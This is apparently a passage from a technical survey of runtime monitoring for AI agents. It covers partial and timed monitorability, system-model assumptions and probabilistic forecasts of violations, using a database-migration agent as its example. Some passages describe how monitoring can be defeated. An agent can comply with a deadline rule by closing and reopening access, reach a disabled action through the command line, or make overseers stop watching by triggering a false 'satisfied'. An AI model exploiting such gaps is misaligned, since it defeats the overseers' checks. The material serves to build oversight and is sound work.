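For rules with ugly prefixes, Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, proposed a fourth verdict, "give up". A monitor reports it when the prefix is ugly, and then stops. Engineers usually discard rules that are not strongly monitorable, but a monitor that can give up can still check the parts of such a rule that a prefix can settle. An extended version of the paper, *Towards partial monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2025), builds such a monitor in three steps:

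1. Build the ordinary LTL3 monitor.
2. For each state whose verdict is "undecided", search for a path to a state whose verdict is "satisfied" or "violated".
3. If no such path exists, change the state's verdict to "give up".

The search takes time polynomial in the size of the LTL3 monitor. In tests on more than 10,000 random formulas, it added little to the time needed to build the monitor.

Ferrando and Cardoso apply the method to a simulated rover that inspects tanks of radioactive material. Under one rule, the rover must record only low radiation readings until its first medium or high one, and any other event before then violates the rule. If that reading is high, the rover must eventually head for decontamination, so the verdict stays open until it receives the command to go, which satisfies the rule. If the reading is medium, the rover must keep returning to inspect the tanks forever.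 No event can then satisfy or violate the rule, so the monitor stops checking it.

A monitor can also stop tracking individual events once they can no longer affect the verdict. After a high reading, only the command to go to decontamination can change the verdict, so the rover no longer needs to send the monitor its other data. In tests on random safety and co-safety formulas with random traces, this more than halved the amount of data the monitors received. Random traces may settle rules much sooner than real ones do, so the saving could be smaller in practice. The saving would matter most for facts that take the most work to establish. For example, if the labelling function queries a language model to check whether a message counts as an approval, the monitor can skip that query once approvals no longer affect the verdict.

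"Give up" tells an overseer that neither verdict can come. But on many prefixes only one of them is impossible. Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022), in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, built a monitor that also detects this. It replaces the rule with two simpler ones:

- The **safety completion** is the strictest safety rule that permits every run the original permits. A prefix violates it exactly when it violates the original.
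- The **co-safety completion** is the most permissive co-safety rule that permits only runs the original permits. A prefix satisfies it exactly when it satisfies the original.

Both completions are monitorable, even if the original is not. The monitor follows both and combines their verdicts:

| Safety completion | Co-safety completion | Verdict on the original rule |
|---|---|---|
| violated | violated | violated |
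| satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| undecided | undecided | undecided, both verdicts possible |
| satisfied | undecided | undecided, only "satisfied" possible |
| undecided | violated | undecided, only "violated" possible |
| satisfied | violated | give up |

For the joint rule made of rules 1 and 2, the safety completion is rule 1. No prefix can satisfy the joint rule, so its co-safety completion permits no runs and counts as violated from the start. Before the approval, the monitor therefore reports that only "violated" is possible. The approval satisfies the safety completion, which rules out "violated" too, so the monitor stops.

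Ciccone and colleagues prove that every prefix has a continuation on which their monitor reaches "satisfied", "violated" or "give up", although a particular run may never reach any of these verdicts. In their tests on more than 100,000 random formulas, checking an event took about a microsecond, however long the trace was.

"Only 'violated' possible" and "presumably violated" are easy to confuse but mean different things. Take the rule "never delete" and an agent that has deleted nothing. The agent would comply if it stopped now, so the RV-LTL verdict is "presumably satisfied". But no prefix can prove that the agent will never delete anything, so the only definite verdict still possible is "violated".

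The evidence is mixed on whether giving up partway through a run is useful in practice. Every formula that Bauer and colleagues tested was either strongly monitorable or impossible to settle from the start, so no monitor would have had to give up later. But combining simpler rules can produce a rule that becomes impossible to settle during a run. If the parts are joined with "and", as in the joint rule for the migration, the company can monitor each part separately. The rover's rule can't be split this way, because its two branches are joined with "or" and the first medium or high reading determines which one applies.

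Stopping early can also discard useful information. For rule 2, a monitor of this kind would stop before the first event, whereas an RV-LTL monitor would keep showing whether the agent had left access open. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that a four-valued reading can make it worthwhile to monitor rules that LTL3 can never settle. Another reason to keep monitoring agents is that their runs can end. An ugly prefix rules out a verdict only while the run continues, and once the run has ended for good, the last lean on rule 2 is the verdict.

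### How long a verdict must take

A monitor for a rule with deadlines can tell an overseer how soon a verdict could arrive. Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2025), in *Time for Timed Monitorability*, study traces in which every event has a time. Their monitor reads the current time as well as the events, because time alone can settle a rule. One of their examples, with the migration's events in place of letters, requires the agent to take a snapshot within the first 10 minutes and to delete nothing in the first 20. Suppose the agent takes the snapshot at minute 3 and opens access at minute 7, and then nothing else happens:

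| Time | Verdict |
|---|---|
| minute 7 | undecided |
| minute 13 | undecided |
| minute 22 | satisfied |

The period in which a deletion was forbidden has passed by minute 22, so the rule holds whatever comes next. If the agent had deleted the records at minute 12, the verdict would immediately have been "violated".

Grosen and colleagues refine "undecided" in two ways. The first is a step-bounded horizon, which is the smallest number of further events that could produce a definite verdict, counted separately for "satisfied" and "violated". If a rule allows an agent at most three failed logins, a violation is at least four events away at the start of the run and one event closer after each failure. An overseer could use that count to intervene before the last permitted attempt. Under rule 1, a violation is only one event away until the approval comes, so an overseer would get no advance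 notice of an unapproved deletion from the count.

The other refinement, a time-horizon verdict, replaces "undecided" with the shortest times until the verdict could become "satisfied" or "violated". Suppose an agent must send a status report between minute 20 and minute 40, and the monitor last read an event at minute 5.1. The verdict could become "satisfied" in 14.9 minutes at the earliest, when the reporting period begins, or "violated" in 34.9 minutes at the earliest, when the period ends.

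Rule 3, which gives the agent ten minutes to close any access it opens, produces a countdown:

| Time | Situation | Earliest "satisfied" | Earliest "violated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | access is closed | never | in 10 minutes |
| 14:02 | agent opens access | never | in 10 minutes |
| 14:09 | access is still open | never | in 3 minutes |
| 14:10 | agent closes access | never | in 10 minutes |

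The monitor can never return "satisfied", because the agent could always open access again and leave it open. At 14:00, a violation could occur in ten minutes at the earliest, if the agent opens access immediately.

A verdict cannot come before these times, but it may come much later or not at all. If both times are infinite, no verdict can ever come, and the monitor can stop. Knowing the times also saves computation. If nothing happens after 14:09, the monitor for rule 3 doesn't need to check the rule again before 14:12. Grosen and colleagues show that a monitor can calculate the next useful moment to check, assuming no new events, with much less computation than the full time horizon requires.

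Whether a program can compute these answers depends on how the rule is written. Grosen and colleagues represent rules as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks that transitions can test and reset. A timed automaton is deterministic if each event at a given time leads to only one next state, and nondeterministic if it may lead to several.

| Question | Deterministic | Nondeterministic |
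|---|---|---|
| What is the verdict on the current prefix? | computable | not computable |
| Is the rule weakly or strongly monitorable? | decidable | undecidable |
| Can "violated" come within n events? | decidable | decidable |
| Can "satisfied" come within n events? | decidable | undecidable |
| How soon could each verdict come? | computable | not computable |

"Undecidable" here means that no algorithm can answer the question for every rule. The difficulty is with the "satisfied" verdict, which before any event is correct only if the automaton accepts every possible timed sequence. No algorithm can test that for all nondeterministic timed automata. An algorithm can check the "violated" verdict, which requires only that the automaton accept no continuation.

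With a deterministic automaton, a program can turn the rule into its negation by changing which runs the automaton accepts. "Satisfied" for the rule is then "violated" for its negation, so the program can use the easier check for both verdicts. This doesn't work with a nondeterministic automaton, but if whoever writes the rule also supplies an automaton for its negation, a program can again compute the verdict on a prefix. MITL, a common timed version of LTL, provides both automata because the negation of an MITL formula is also an MITL formula. Grosen and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can decide strong monitorability in that case.

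Rule 3 avoids these difficulties. A deterministic automaton can check it with one clock. The clock starts when the agent opens access, if none is already open, and stops when the agent closes it.

### Replacing "eventually" with a deadline

Rule 3 adds a ten-minute limit to rule 2, which turns a rule that no prefix can settle into a strongly monitorable one. Any run that violates rule 2 also violates rule 3, because it leaves some access open forever. The monitor reports the violation when the ten minutes pass.

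However, the monitor for rule 3 also reports runs that exceed the limit for good reasons, such as keeping access open while waiting for a slow approval. Such an alarm doesn't show that the agent forgot to close access, but the verdict is permanent, even if the agent closes it a minute later.

A longer deadline would cause fewer such alarms but leave forgotten access open for longer. If the company has records of earlier migrations, it can set the deadline just above the time the slowest legitimate one took; otherwise it has to guess. The verdict "violated" looks the same whether the agent missed a guessed deadline or made an unapproved deletion, so whoever receives the alarm needs to know which rule it concerns and how any deadline was chosen.

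An agent can also meet a deadline without doing what the company wants. An agent that closes access every nine minutes and immediately reopens it complies with both rules, although the database is open almost all day. To limit the total time access is open, the company needs another rule.

The deadline could instead be a number of events, such as 20. Plain LTL can express this with repeated "next" operators, and the monitor then needs no clock. That may suit an agent whose steps vary greatly in length. But if the agent hangs with access open, it produces no further events, and the deadline never arrives.

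Ferrando and Cardoso consider it best to rewrite simple rules that no monitor can settle, though they note that the new rule may be less general. One of their examples requires the rover to keep returning to a tank forever, and the rewritten rule would set a maximum time between visits.

The company could also keep rule 2 and have the monitor alert someone to review the run once the rule had been "presumably violated" for ten minutes without a break. This alert would come at the same moment as the alarm for rule 3 but leave the verdict on rule 2 open. If the agent then closed the access, the lean would return to "presumably satisfied". This approach would also suit policies with no natural deadline, such as the rule about paying invoices, because a late payment would prompt a review without counting as a violation.

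## Deciding earlier with knowledge of the system

An LTL3 verdict depends on all continuations, including those that the agent and its tools can never produce, so it can stay undecided even when a violation is already certain. Suppose that in the data migration, the database server disables the tool for closing access as soon as the agent deletes the old records. An agent that deletes them while access is open can never close it, so it is certain to violate rule 2, which requires it to close any access it opens. An LTL3 monitor still reports "undecided", because it allows for continuations in which the agent closes the access later. A monitor with information about the server can report the violation as soon as the agent deletes the records.

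That information takes the form of a system model, which describes the runs that are possible. (It has nothing to do with the language model inside the agent.) Leucker, in *Sliding between model checking and runtime verification*, defined a reading of LTL, called predictive semantics, that considers only the continuations a system model allows. Later work added a fourth verdict. After a prefix u, the verdict on a rule φ is then

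- **out of model** (×) if the system model allows no run that begins with u,
- **satisfied** (⊤) if it allows such runs and all of them satisfy φ,
- **violated** (⊥) if it allows such runs and none of them satisfies φ,
- **undecided** (?) in all other cases.

The system model must include every run that the real system can produce, but it may also include runs that the real system cannot produce. Definite verdicts are then correct, because whatever holds for all runs in the model also holds for all real runs. The extra runs can at worst keep a verdict undecided for longer than necessary.

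A system model that allows every sequence of events gives the same verdicts as LTL3. If the model instead allowed exactly the runs of the real system, the monitor would have to work out, before the first event, whether every run complies with the rule. This is model checking, which is often too hard for large systems. Leucker therefore proposes a simplified system model, which can be as coarse as the available computing power requires.

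### The migration with a disabled tool

The system model for the migration needs only two states, *records present* and *records deleted*. Any event can happen in the first state, and deleting the records leads to the second. Any event except closing access can happen in the second state. The system model does not specify whether or when the agent will delete the records.

For rule 2, the verdict depends on whether access is open and whether the records still exist:

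| Access | Records | Can the run still comply? | Can it still violate the rule? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | present | yes | yes | undecided |
| open | present | yes | yes | undecided |
| closed | deleted | yes, if access stays closed | yes, if the agent reopens access | undecided |
| open | deleted | no | yes | violated |

If the agent opens access at 14:02 and deletes the records at 14:05, the monitor reports the violation at 14:05. Without the system model, a monitor for rule 2 would never report it, and a monitor for rule 3, the version with a ten-minute deadline, would report it at 14:12.

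The third row is still undecided because the agent could open access again. If the server also disabled the tool for opening access, a violation would no longer be possible, and the verdict would be "satisfied". Rule 2 would then have both good and bad prefixes, although under LTL3 it has neither.

An early verdict is most useful if it comes before the event that makes a violation inevitable. *General Anticipatory Runtime Verification* (Hipler, Kallwies and colleagues) gives the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot in a house with four rooms. The robot's battery must not fall below 5% outside the room with the charging station, and each move to another room uses 3%. From the farthest room, the robot has to pass through another room to reach the charger, so if it has less than 8% left there, it is certain to break the rule. Before each move, the monitor works out whether entering a room would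 make a violation inevitable, and the robot's planning software can avoid that room. Similarly, a monitor that checked the migration agent's deletion before the server carried it out could show that the agent has to close access first.

### Building the monitor

The construction extends the one for LTL3, which starts with a compliance automaton and a violation automaton for the rule. Leucker combines each of them with the system model. Each state of the combined automaton is a pair of one state from the rule's automaton and one from the system model, and an event can occur only if both allow it. The emptiness check then runs on these pairs, and the remaining stages are the same as for LTL3.

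For rule 2, the compliance automaton has a state *clear*, in which no access is open, and a state *owing*, in which the agent still has to close access. It accepts runs that visit *clear* infinitely often. Only a closing event leads from *owing* back to *clear*. No closing event is possible from the pair (*owing*, *records deleted*), so the pair fails the emptiness check and no compliant run is left. The violation automaton can still continue, so the verdict is "violated".

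Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, treat the system model as an assumption that may turn out to be false. Their algorithm keeps two sets of possible states, one for each combined automaton, and updates both after every event. The verdict depends only on which sets are empty:

| Compliance set | Violation set | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
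| not empty | not empty | undecided |
| not empty | empty | satisfied |
| empty | not empty | violated |
| empty | empty | out of model |

The time needed to process each event doesn't grow with the length of the trace. The algorithm also lets a monitor restart its check of a rule partway through a run without losing track of earlier events. Suppose the rule is "never delete" and the system model allows at most one deletion. The first deletion violates the rule. After a reset, the monitor reports "satisfied" for the rest of the run, because no second deletion is possible. A monitor restarted from scratch would report "undecided", because it would have no record of the first deletion.

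The same researchers built the method into a tool (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, *NuRV*). The tool extends an existing model checker and can generate monitors as stand-alone code in C, C++, Common Lisp and Java. It can also translate a monitor back into the model checker's own language, so an engineer can verify the monitor itself.

Using a system model to decide earlier takes more computation. In the worst case, the size of Leucker's monitor is doubly exponential in the length of the rule and exponential in the size of the system model. Tian (2022) proves in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems* that monitoring under assumptions is in general as hard as model checking. If the system model contains unbounded quantities, such as a counter without a maximum, there may be no algorithm that always finds the verdict. With two states, as in the migration, the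 extra computation is negligible.

Tian shows that the verdicts change if the assumption is written into the rule, as in "if the server never allows closing after a deletion, then the agent closes any access it opens". After the agent has deleted the records with access open, the access could still conceivably close, which would make the "if" part false and the whole sentence true. The sentence is false if the access stays open, so an LTL3 monitor reports "undecided". Joining the assumption and the rule with "and" would produce the early alarm, but the monitor would then report "violated" both when the agent broke the rule and when the assumption was wrong.

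A related method predicts a short stretch of the future instead of describing all possible runs. Tian explains that an analysis of the program's code finds events that are certain to come next, and the monitor evaluates the rule as if they had already happened. This can't work for the text a language model is about to write, but it could work for a script the agent launches. If the script is certain to delete the records before anything else can happen, a monitor for rule 1 can report the missing approval when the script starts.

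### Making more rules monitorable

Under LTL3, rule 2 is not even weakly monitorable. It becomes monitorable when the system model includes the disabled tool, because every prefix can then be extended to one with a definite verdict. Opening access and then deleting the records guarantees a violation, and if the records have already been deleted, opening access is enough. But if an agent opens access and then neither deletes the records nor closes the access, the monitor still returns "undecided" forever, so it can't replace a deadline even with the system model.

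In *Monitorability Under Assumptions*, Henzinger and Saraç use a different assumption for a rule of the same form, which requires an acknowledgement after every request. They assume that if a second request arrives before the first is acknowledged, no acknowledgement will ever come again, so two requests in a row prove a violation. They also show that every rule is monitorable under some assumption, but this result gives no reason to believe that the assumption is true of a particular system.

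Henzinger and Saraç show that a stronger assumption can also make a monitorable rule unmonitorable. The rule "never delete, and from some point on stay idle forever" is monitorable without assumptions, because a deletion at any time would violate it. If we assume the server never lets the agent delete anything, only the second part is left to check, and no prefix can settle it. As long as the assumption is true, the company loses nothing by adding it, because the only verdicts that disappear concern deletions that could never have happened.

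It is less clear how often assumptions help in practice. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta tested 55 common patterns of rules with the assumption that a certain condition, s, starts to hold at most twice. The assumption made eight unmonitorable patterns monitorable. One was "p must always be followed by s", the form of rule 2. Once s has started and ended for the second time, the next p violates the rule. For fifteen patterns, the assumption could produce an earlier verdict. But in a test on 500 random traces, only five patterns got earlier verdicts on more than 50 traces. Cimatti and colleagues concede that the assumption may look artificial, and a different one would have helped with different rules.

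Their second test used a simplified factory, in which a belt carries bottles past two filling stations to a final position. Every bottle there must contain both ingredients. In one run, a fault that the monitor couldn't observe left a bottle without the first ingredient. A monitor with a model of the factory reported the violation at step 6, while the bottle was still at the first station, whereas a monitor without one reported it at step 10, when the bottle had reached the end. The model helped because nothing further down the line could repair the mistake. The disabled tool has the same effect in the migration.

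### Which parts of an agent system to model

Engineers usually have design documents for a factory, but nobody has a usable description of everything a language model might write. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, distinguishes white-box systems, whose model matches the implementation, from black-box systems, which have no reliable model. Gray-box systems lie in between. Their model leaves some behaviour open, and an observer learns what the system does only during the run. An AI agent is a gray-box system because ordinary software determines which tool calls can take effect, while the language model chooses among them. The robot example is also gray-box, since Hipler and colleagues model the map and the battery but leave the route open.

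Three kinds of facts about an agent are suitable for a system model:

- **Tool permissions**, such as which tools work at which stage. A company could write a hook that blocks the closing tool after a deletion, and the assumption would then hold for every call that passes through the hook.
- **Workflow graphs**, if ordinary code determines which step or which agent comes next. A graph that exists only as an instruction in the prompt doesn't count.
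- **Fixed interfaces**, such as a database that cannot delete the same record twice, or an agent loop that always runs a requested tool before it queries the language model again.

The system model should allow the language model to choose any words, call the permitted tools in any order, or never call a tool at all. An agent's long record of closing access supports a forecast that it will do so again, but a migration with open access is still possible.

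Engineers may be especially tempted to make false assumptions based on the agent's instructions. Suppose the prompt forbids deletion before approval, and an engineer adds to the system model that the agent never deletes before approval. The monitor will then report "satisfied" for rule 1 before the agent has done anything, because the system model already assumes the behavior the company wanted to check and so contains no run that violates the rule.

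Permissions also have to block every way the agent could produce the same effect. Disabling the closing tool doesn't make closing impossible if the agent can send the database the same instruction from a command line. The language model can also still request the disabled tool, and the request will appear in the record. If the labelling function counts that failed request as "close", the monitor will report "out of model" even though the server did what the engineer assumed.

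### When the assumption is wrong

Suppose the company has updated the server so that the closing tool keeps working after a deletion, but nobody has updated the system model. The agent carries out the migration in the original order:

| Step | Event | Verdict on rule 2 | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | snapshot | undecided | access is closed |
| 2 | open access | undecided | access is open |
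| 3 | approve | undecided | access is open |
| 4 | delete | violated | access is open, and the agent can still close it |
| 5 | close access | out of model | access is closed |

The verdict at step 4 is wrong, but it looks the same as a correct one. Under Leucker's original definition, the monitor would have no meaningful verdict at step 5, because when no continuations are left, it is trivially true both that every continuation complies with the rule and that every continuation violates it. Leucker's later slides, *LTL semantics for Runtime Verification*, therefore give such prefixes a separate verdict, as Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta do. At step 5, the verdict "out of model" cancels the reported violation and shows that the system model needs correcting.

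The correction may come too late. If an overseer ended the run at step 4 because of the alarm, the access would stay open. That would make the false verdict true, and no later event would contradict the system model.

A false "satisfied" can do more harm, because people may stop watching. Suppose that, in the system model, both access tools stop working once the records are deleted. The agent closes access and deletes the records, and the monitor reports "satisfied". If the agent then reopens access from the command line, a monitor that is still running will report "out of model", but one that stopped at "satisfied" will report nothing. Under LTL3, a monitor can safely stop at "satisfied" or "violated", but with a system model it has to keep running because either verdict can still change to "out of model".

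An "out of model" verdict does not by itself show that the agent broke the rule. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with the timed rule that Grosen and colleagues also use, which requires a snapshot in the first 10 minutes and no deletion in the first 20. The paper assumes that no deletion can occur in the first minute or within ten minutes after a snapshot. If the agent takes snapshots at minutes 3 and 12 and has deleted nothing by then, the monitor can report "satisfied" at minute 12 instead of waiting until minute 20 has passed. A deletion at minute 21 would break the assumption and change the verdict to "out of model", although the agent had complied with the rule.

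With snapshots at minute 0, between minutes 6 and 7, and between minutes 15 and 16, the monitor can report "satisfied" at minute 16 without being able to observe deletions, but that verdict depends entirely on the assumption. If a deletion did occur, nothing in the trace would contradict the system model, so the monitor would keep reporting "satisfied". The fourth verdict doesn't help here because it protects only against errors that the monitor can observe.

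Once the verdict is "out of model", the monitor provides no information about the rule. A company can therefore run an ordinary monitor alongside it, whose verdicts don't depend on the system model. At step 5 of the migration, an RV-LTL monitor would report "presumably satisfied", since the agent has closed the access. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta also point out that a monitor whose rule is "true" checks only whether the system behaves as its model describes. If the company ran one such monitor for each assumption, an engineer could often tell which assumption had failed.

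## Estimating how an open run will end

A system model shows which continuations are possible, but not how likely they are. After the migration agent opens access, the verdict on rule 2 is undecided whether the agent forgets to close access in one run out of a thousand or in half of them. An overseer would want to treat two such agents differently, so researchers have built monitors that attach a number to an undecided verdict. The number may come from a statistical model of the agent, from sampled continuations of the run, or from comparing the run's scores with those of earlier runs. Unlike an LTL3 verdict with correct labels, these forecasts can be wrong. The numbers measure different things, and only some are probabilities.

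### Predicting from the current run alone

*Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) describes a monitor that makes a prediction for any LTL rule without data from earlier runs. The method assumes that the system is a Markov chain with finitely many states, which means that the probability of moving to each next state depends only on the current state. The monitor isn't given a model of the chain, but it can observe the system's current state, and it also tracks the state of an automaton for the rule.

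On good and bad prefixes, the monitor gives the same verdict as LTL3. On an open prefix, it works as follows:

1. It builds a chain from the states and moves in the trace. The probability of each move is the share of times the system made that move when leaving that state. No other chain gives the trace a higher probability.
2. It finds the group of states at the end of this chain that has no way out.
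3. It predicts "true" if a run that kept visiting all the states in that group would satisfy the rule, and "false" if it would not.

Fischer proves that in a chain built this way, the probability that the run will satisfy the rule is always 0 or 1 (a zero-one law). Because the trace is a single path, the chain has only one group of states that the run can't leave once it enters. With probability 1, the run reaches that group and visits each of its states infinitely often, which determines whether the rule holds. For example, if an agent has repeatedly opened and closed access, the group contains both the open and the closed state, and the monitor predicts that rule 2 will hold.

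The construction doesn't work when the current state is new, because the trace contains no move out of it. The monitor then returns "?". This can happen only finitely many times in a finite chain.

To show how well the trace supports the prediction, the monitor also reports a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the trace in the constructed chain, divided by its highest probability in any chain where the prediction could fail. The ratio is

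(1 / (1 − p_min))ᵐ

where m is the number of times the trace has left the least-visited state in the final group. The user has to supply p_min, a lower bound on the probability of every move that the system can make. If p_min is 10%, the trace must leave every state in the group 44 times before the ratio reaches 100. If p_min is 1%, it takes 459 times.

Without a lower bound, the system could always have a way out too improbable to have shown up yet, and the ratio would stay at 1. Given the bound, Fischer proves that with probability 1 the prediction eventually becomes correct and stays correct, and the ratio then grows without limit. But a ratio of 100 does not mean that the prediction is 99% certain. Calculating such a probability would require assuming how likely each possible chain was to begin with, which Fischer considers inappropriate for engineered systems.

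The only experiment uses artificial chains in which about 58% of runs satisfy the rule. Testing each run until the ratio reached 100 gave a good estimate of that share when the final groups were small. With larger groups, this method became less efficient because the ratio depends on the least-visited state.

Agents built on language models fit these assumptions poorly. A model's next output can depend on all the text in its context, so that text is part of the agent's state. Because the text changes at every step, the same state almost never recurs, and the monitor keeps returning "?".

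Coarser states would repeat more often. Suppose the monitor records only whether access is open and whether the old records still exist. The agent opens access and waits ten steps for approval. The trace now contains no transition out of the open state, so the monitor predicts that the run will violate rule 2, with a ratio of about 2.9 if p_min is 10%. Then the approval arrives, and the agent deletes the records and closes access. The prediction was wrong because the agent's next move depended on whether a person had answered, which the coarse state left out.

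### Learning a chain from earlier runs

A company with records of earlier runs can estimate the probabilities from those instead. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes each state by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether a stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen, and counts the moves between states. In its example, 31 of the 184 recorded moves from "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to the stove being on, so the estimated probability is about 17%. It adds one to the count of every physically possible move so that a move missing from the records doesn't get a probability of zero.

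A program uses these probabilities to compute how likely the run is to stay safe from each state onwards. The risk of a violation over the rest of the run can be much higher than the risk at the next step. Suppose that in earlier migrations, at each step with access open, the agent kept it open 80% of the time, closed it for good 15% of the time and ended the run without closing it, which is a violation, 5% of the time. If r is the probability that the run ends with access open, then r = 0.05 + 0.80r, which gives r = 25%, five times the risk at the next step.

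Wang and colleagues tested the method on a language-model agent that carried out household tasks in a simulation, with 30 recorded runs per task. When the estimated probability of staying safe fell below a threshold, the monitor either stopped the run or added a warning to the agent's prompt.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
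| stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping runs at a forecast threshold of 0.5 reduced unsafe runs by 47% and completed tasks by 31%. The larger drop in unsafe runs shows that the forecasts contained some information, but they did not separate unsafe runs well from runs that would have completed the task.

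The same method gave early warnings of traffic violations and collisions in a driving simulator, where the driving software was not a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor warned up to 15.8 seconds ahead and raised no false alarms on safe drives. At 0.7, it warned up to 38.7 seconds ahead, but the false alarm rate was 100%. The longer warning time is weak evidence of a good forecast, because a monitor that raises an alarm on every drive can easily raise it early.

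Thirty runs are also far too few for a statistical guarantee. Wang and colleagues calculate that each household task would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to keep the error within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. That guarantee covers only errors from having too little data. If the yes-or-no facts leave out something that affects the agent's behaviour, as they did in the migration with the pending approval, more runs won't correct the estimate. Wang and colleagues name this as a main threat to their results.

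### Sampling the agent's next steps

A monitor can forecast violations without simplified states by sampling several continuations of the current prefix from the agent's own language model. Alamdari and colleagues add this kind of forecast to TRAC, their progression algorithm. In each sample, the model produces k further outputs, and TRAC checks them against the rule. The share of samples that violate the rule is the estimated risk for the next k steps. The monitor intervenes if this risk reaches a threshold.

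They tested the method with k = 3 in three text-based environments, where agents planned truck deliveries, cooked a meal or mixed paints in a simulated laboratory. The rules included delivering one package before another and going through a door immediately after opening it. The agents' prompts repeated the rules at every step, but the agents still broke some of them. In 40 runs per setting, Alamdari and colleagues compared agents without intervention to agents with one of three interventions:

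- **Resampling:** the model generates five outputs, and the monitor picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- **Reminder:** the monitor adds the residual obligation of the endangered rule to the prompt, in ordinary language.
- **Substitute model:** a copy of the model chooses the next action, with instructions to follow the rules but none to carry out the task.

The interventions generally reduced violations. Every combination of model and environment improved with at least one of them, though by varying amounts. The agents' task reward, which measured deliveries or progress on the task, did not fall significantly.

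These results don't show how accurate the forecasts were. The comparison was with agents that received no intervention, and reminders at randomly chosen steps might also have prevented some violations. To measure how much the forecasts helped, an experiment would have to include agents that receive equally frequent interventions chosen without the forecasts.

The sampled continuations also differ from real ones. The predictor leaves all future inputs empty, so the model continues without any response from its environment. In the migration, that would leave out the person's answer to a request for approval, which may determine whether the agent deletes anything. The predictor also sampled at a temperature of 0.8, while the agents acted at 0.2. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, so the samples contain more unusual actions. They can overstate the risk of a violation that the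 agent would rarely commit, and understate it when the violation is the agent's most likely action.

The method works for rule 1, which the agent can violate at its next step by deleting the records without approval. It doesn't work for rule 2, because no finite continuation violates that rule, so the estimated risk would always be zero. To get a useful estimate, the monitor would have to sample until the run ended or use a version of the rule with a deadline.

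Even if the samples were perfectly realistic, a small number of them would give only a rough estimate. Suppose 3 of 20 samples contain an unapproved deletion. The estimated risk is 15%, but the true risk could be quite different. A standard way to express this is the 95% Wilson interval. For a share p among n samples, with z = 1.96, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

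For 3 violations in 20 samples, the interval runs from about 5% to 36%. With no violations in 20 samples, it still extends to about 16%. Sampling is therefore better at detecting a large risk than at ruling out a small one. To bring the upper end below 1%, the monitor would need 381 samples without a violation, which at k = 3 means 1,143 model outputs before the agent takes one step.

### Adding up evidence over several steps

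A monitor that makes a new forecast at every step also has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in 20 steps is 64%. A sequential test avoids this by accumulating evidence across steps and controlling the error rate for the whole run.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the classic version in the 1940s. Applied to an agent, it compares two hypotheses: that the run will end badly and that it will end well. After each step, the monitor computes how many times more likely the new observation is in runs that end badly than in runs that end well. It multiplies this likelihood ratio by the ratios from all earlier steps. If α is the acceptable rate of false alarms and β the acceptable rate of missed bad runs, the test has three outcomes:

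- **Will end badly**, if the product reaches (1 − β)/α.
- **Will end well**, if the product falls to β/(1 − α).
- **Undecided**, if the product lies between these limits. The monitor then waits for the next step.

With α = 1% and β = 5%, the upper limit is 95 and the lower limit is about 0.05. Suppose a program gives each of the agent's steps a low score, and low scores are three times as common in runs that end badly as in runs that end well. The product grows to 3, 9, 27, 81 and then 243, so it crosses the upper limit at the fifth step. If each ratio were one-third instead, the product would cross the lower limit at the third step.

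"Undecided" here means the evidence is still too weak to reach a verdict at the chosen error rates. Both outcomes may remain possible even after the test decides, which cannot happen under LTL3.

The probability of a bad ending after a run crosses the upper limit also depends on how common bad endings are. If one run in 1,000 ends badly, a ratio of 243 raises the odds from 1:999 to 243:999, a probability of about 20% rather than 99%.

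Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the observations are independent among runs with the same outcome, and an agent's steps are not. If the agent misreads a message as an approval at one step, it may repeat the mistake in its next four messages. A scoring program then gives five low scores for a single error. If the later four contain no new information, the correct ratio is 3, but the test multiplies five ratios of 3 to get 243 and raises an alarm.

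*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) avoids the independence assumption by computing the ratio for the whole sequence of scores so far. In the example, the ratio would account for the fact that four more low scores usually follow the first in both good and bad runs. If the ratio is exact, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α in a run that ends well is at most α, however long the run is. A threshold of 100 therefore keeps the false alarm rate at or below 1%.

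Nobody knows the exact ratio, so the method estimates it from earlier runs with known outcomes. For each step number, a simple classifier learns to predict success from the scores up to that step. The estimated ratio is the predicted odds of failure divided by the overall odds of failure. If 80% of all runs succeed but the classifier predicts a 40% chance of success for this one, the ratio is (0.6/0.4) / (0.2/0.8) = 6.

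The method sets its alarm limit using other runs that succeeded, rather than relying on 1/α, because the estimate may be wrong. It records the highest ratio each of those runs reached and sets the limit high enough that few of them would have caused an alarm. A safety margin allows for the limited number of runs. To keep false alarms below 1% with 95% confidence, the method needs at least 299 successful runs. With fewer, it sets the limit to infinity and never raises an alarm.

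Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics problems and quiz-like questions. On one set, with false alarms limited to 40%, it detected 78% of the failing runs and stopped 31% of the successful ones. The raw scores detected 84% of the failing runs but stopped 60% of the successful ones. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping runs early reduced the text the model generated by 16%, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%.

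In these tests, a run was bad if its final answer was wrong. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest using the method for unsafe runs too, but the classifiers would need enough recorded violations to learn from, and a company may have only a handful for a rule that agents rarely break. The method also can't accept a run as successful until the run has ended without an alarm.

### Training a model to raise the alarm

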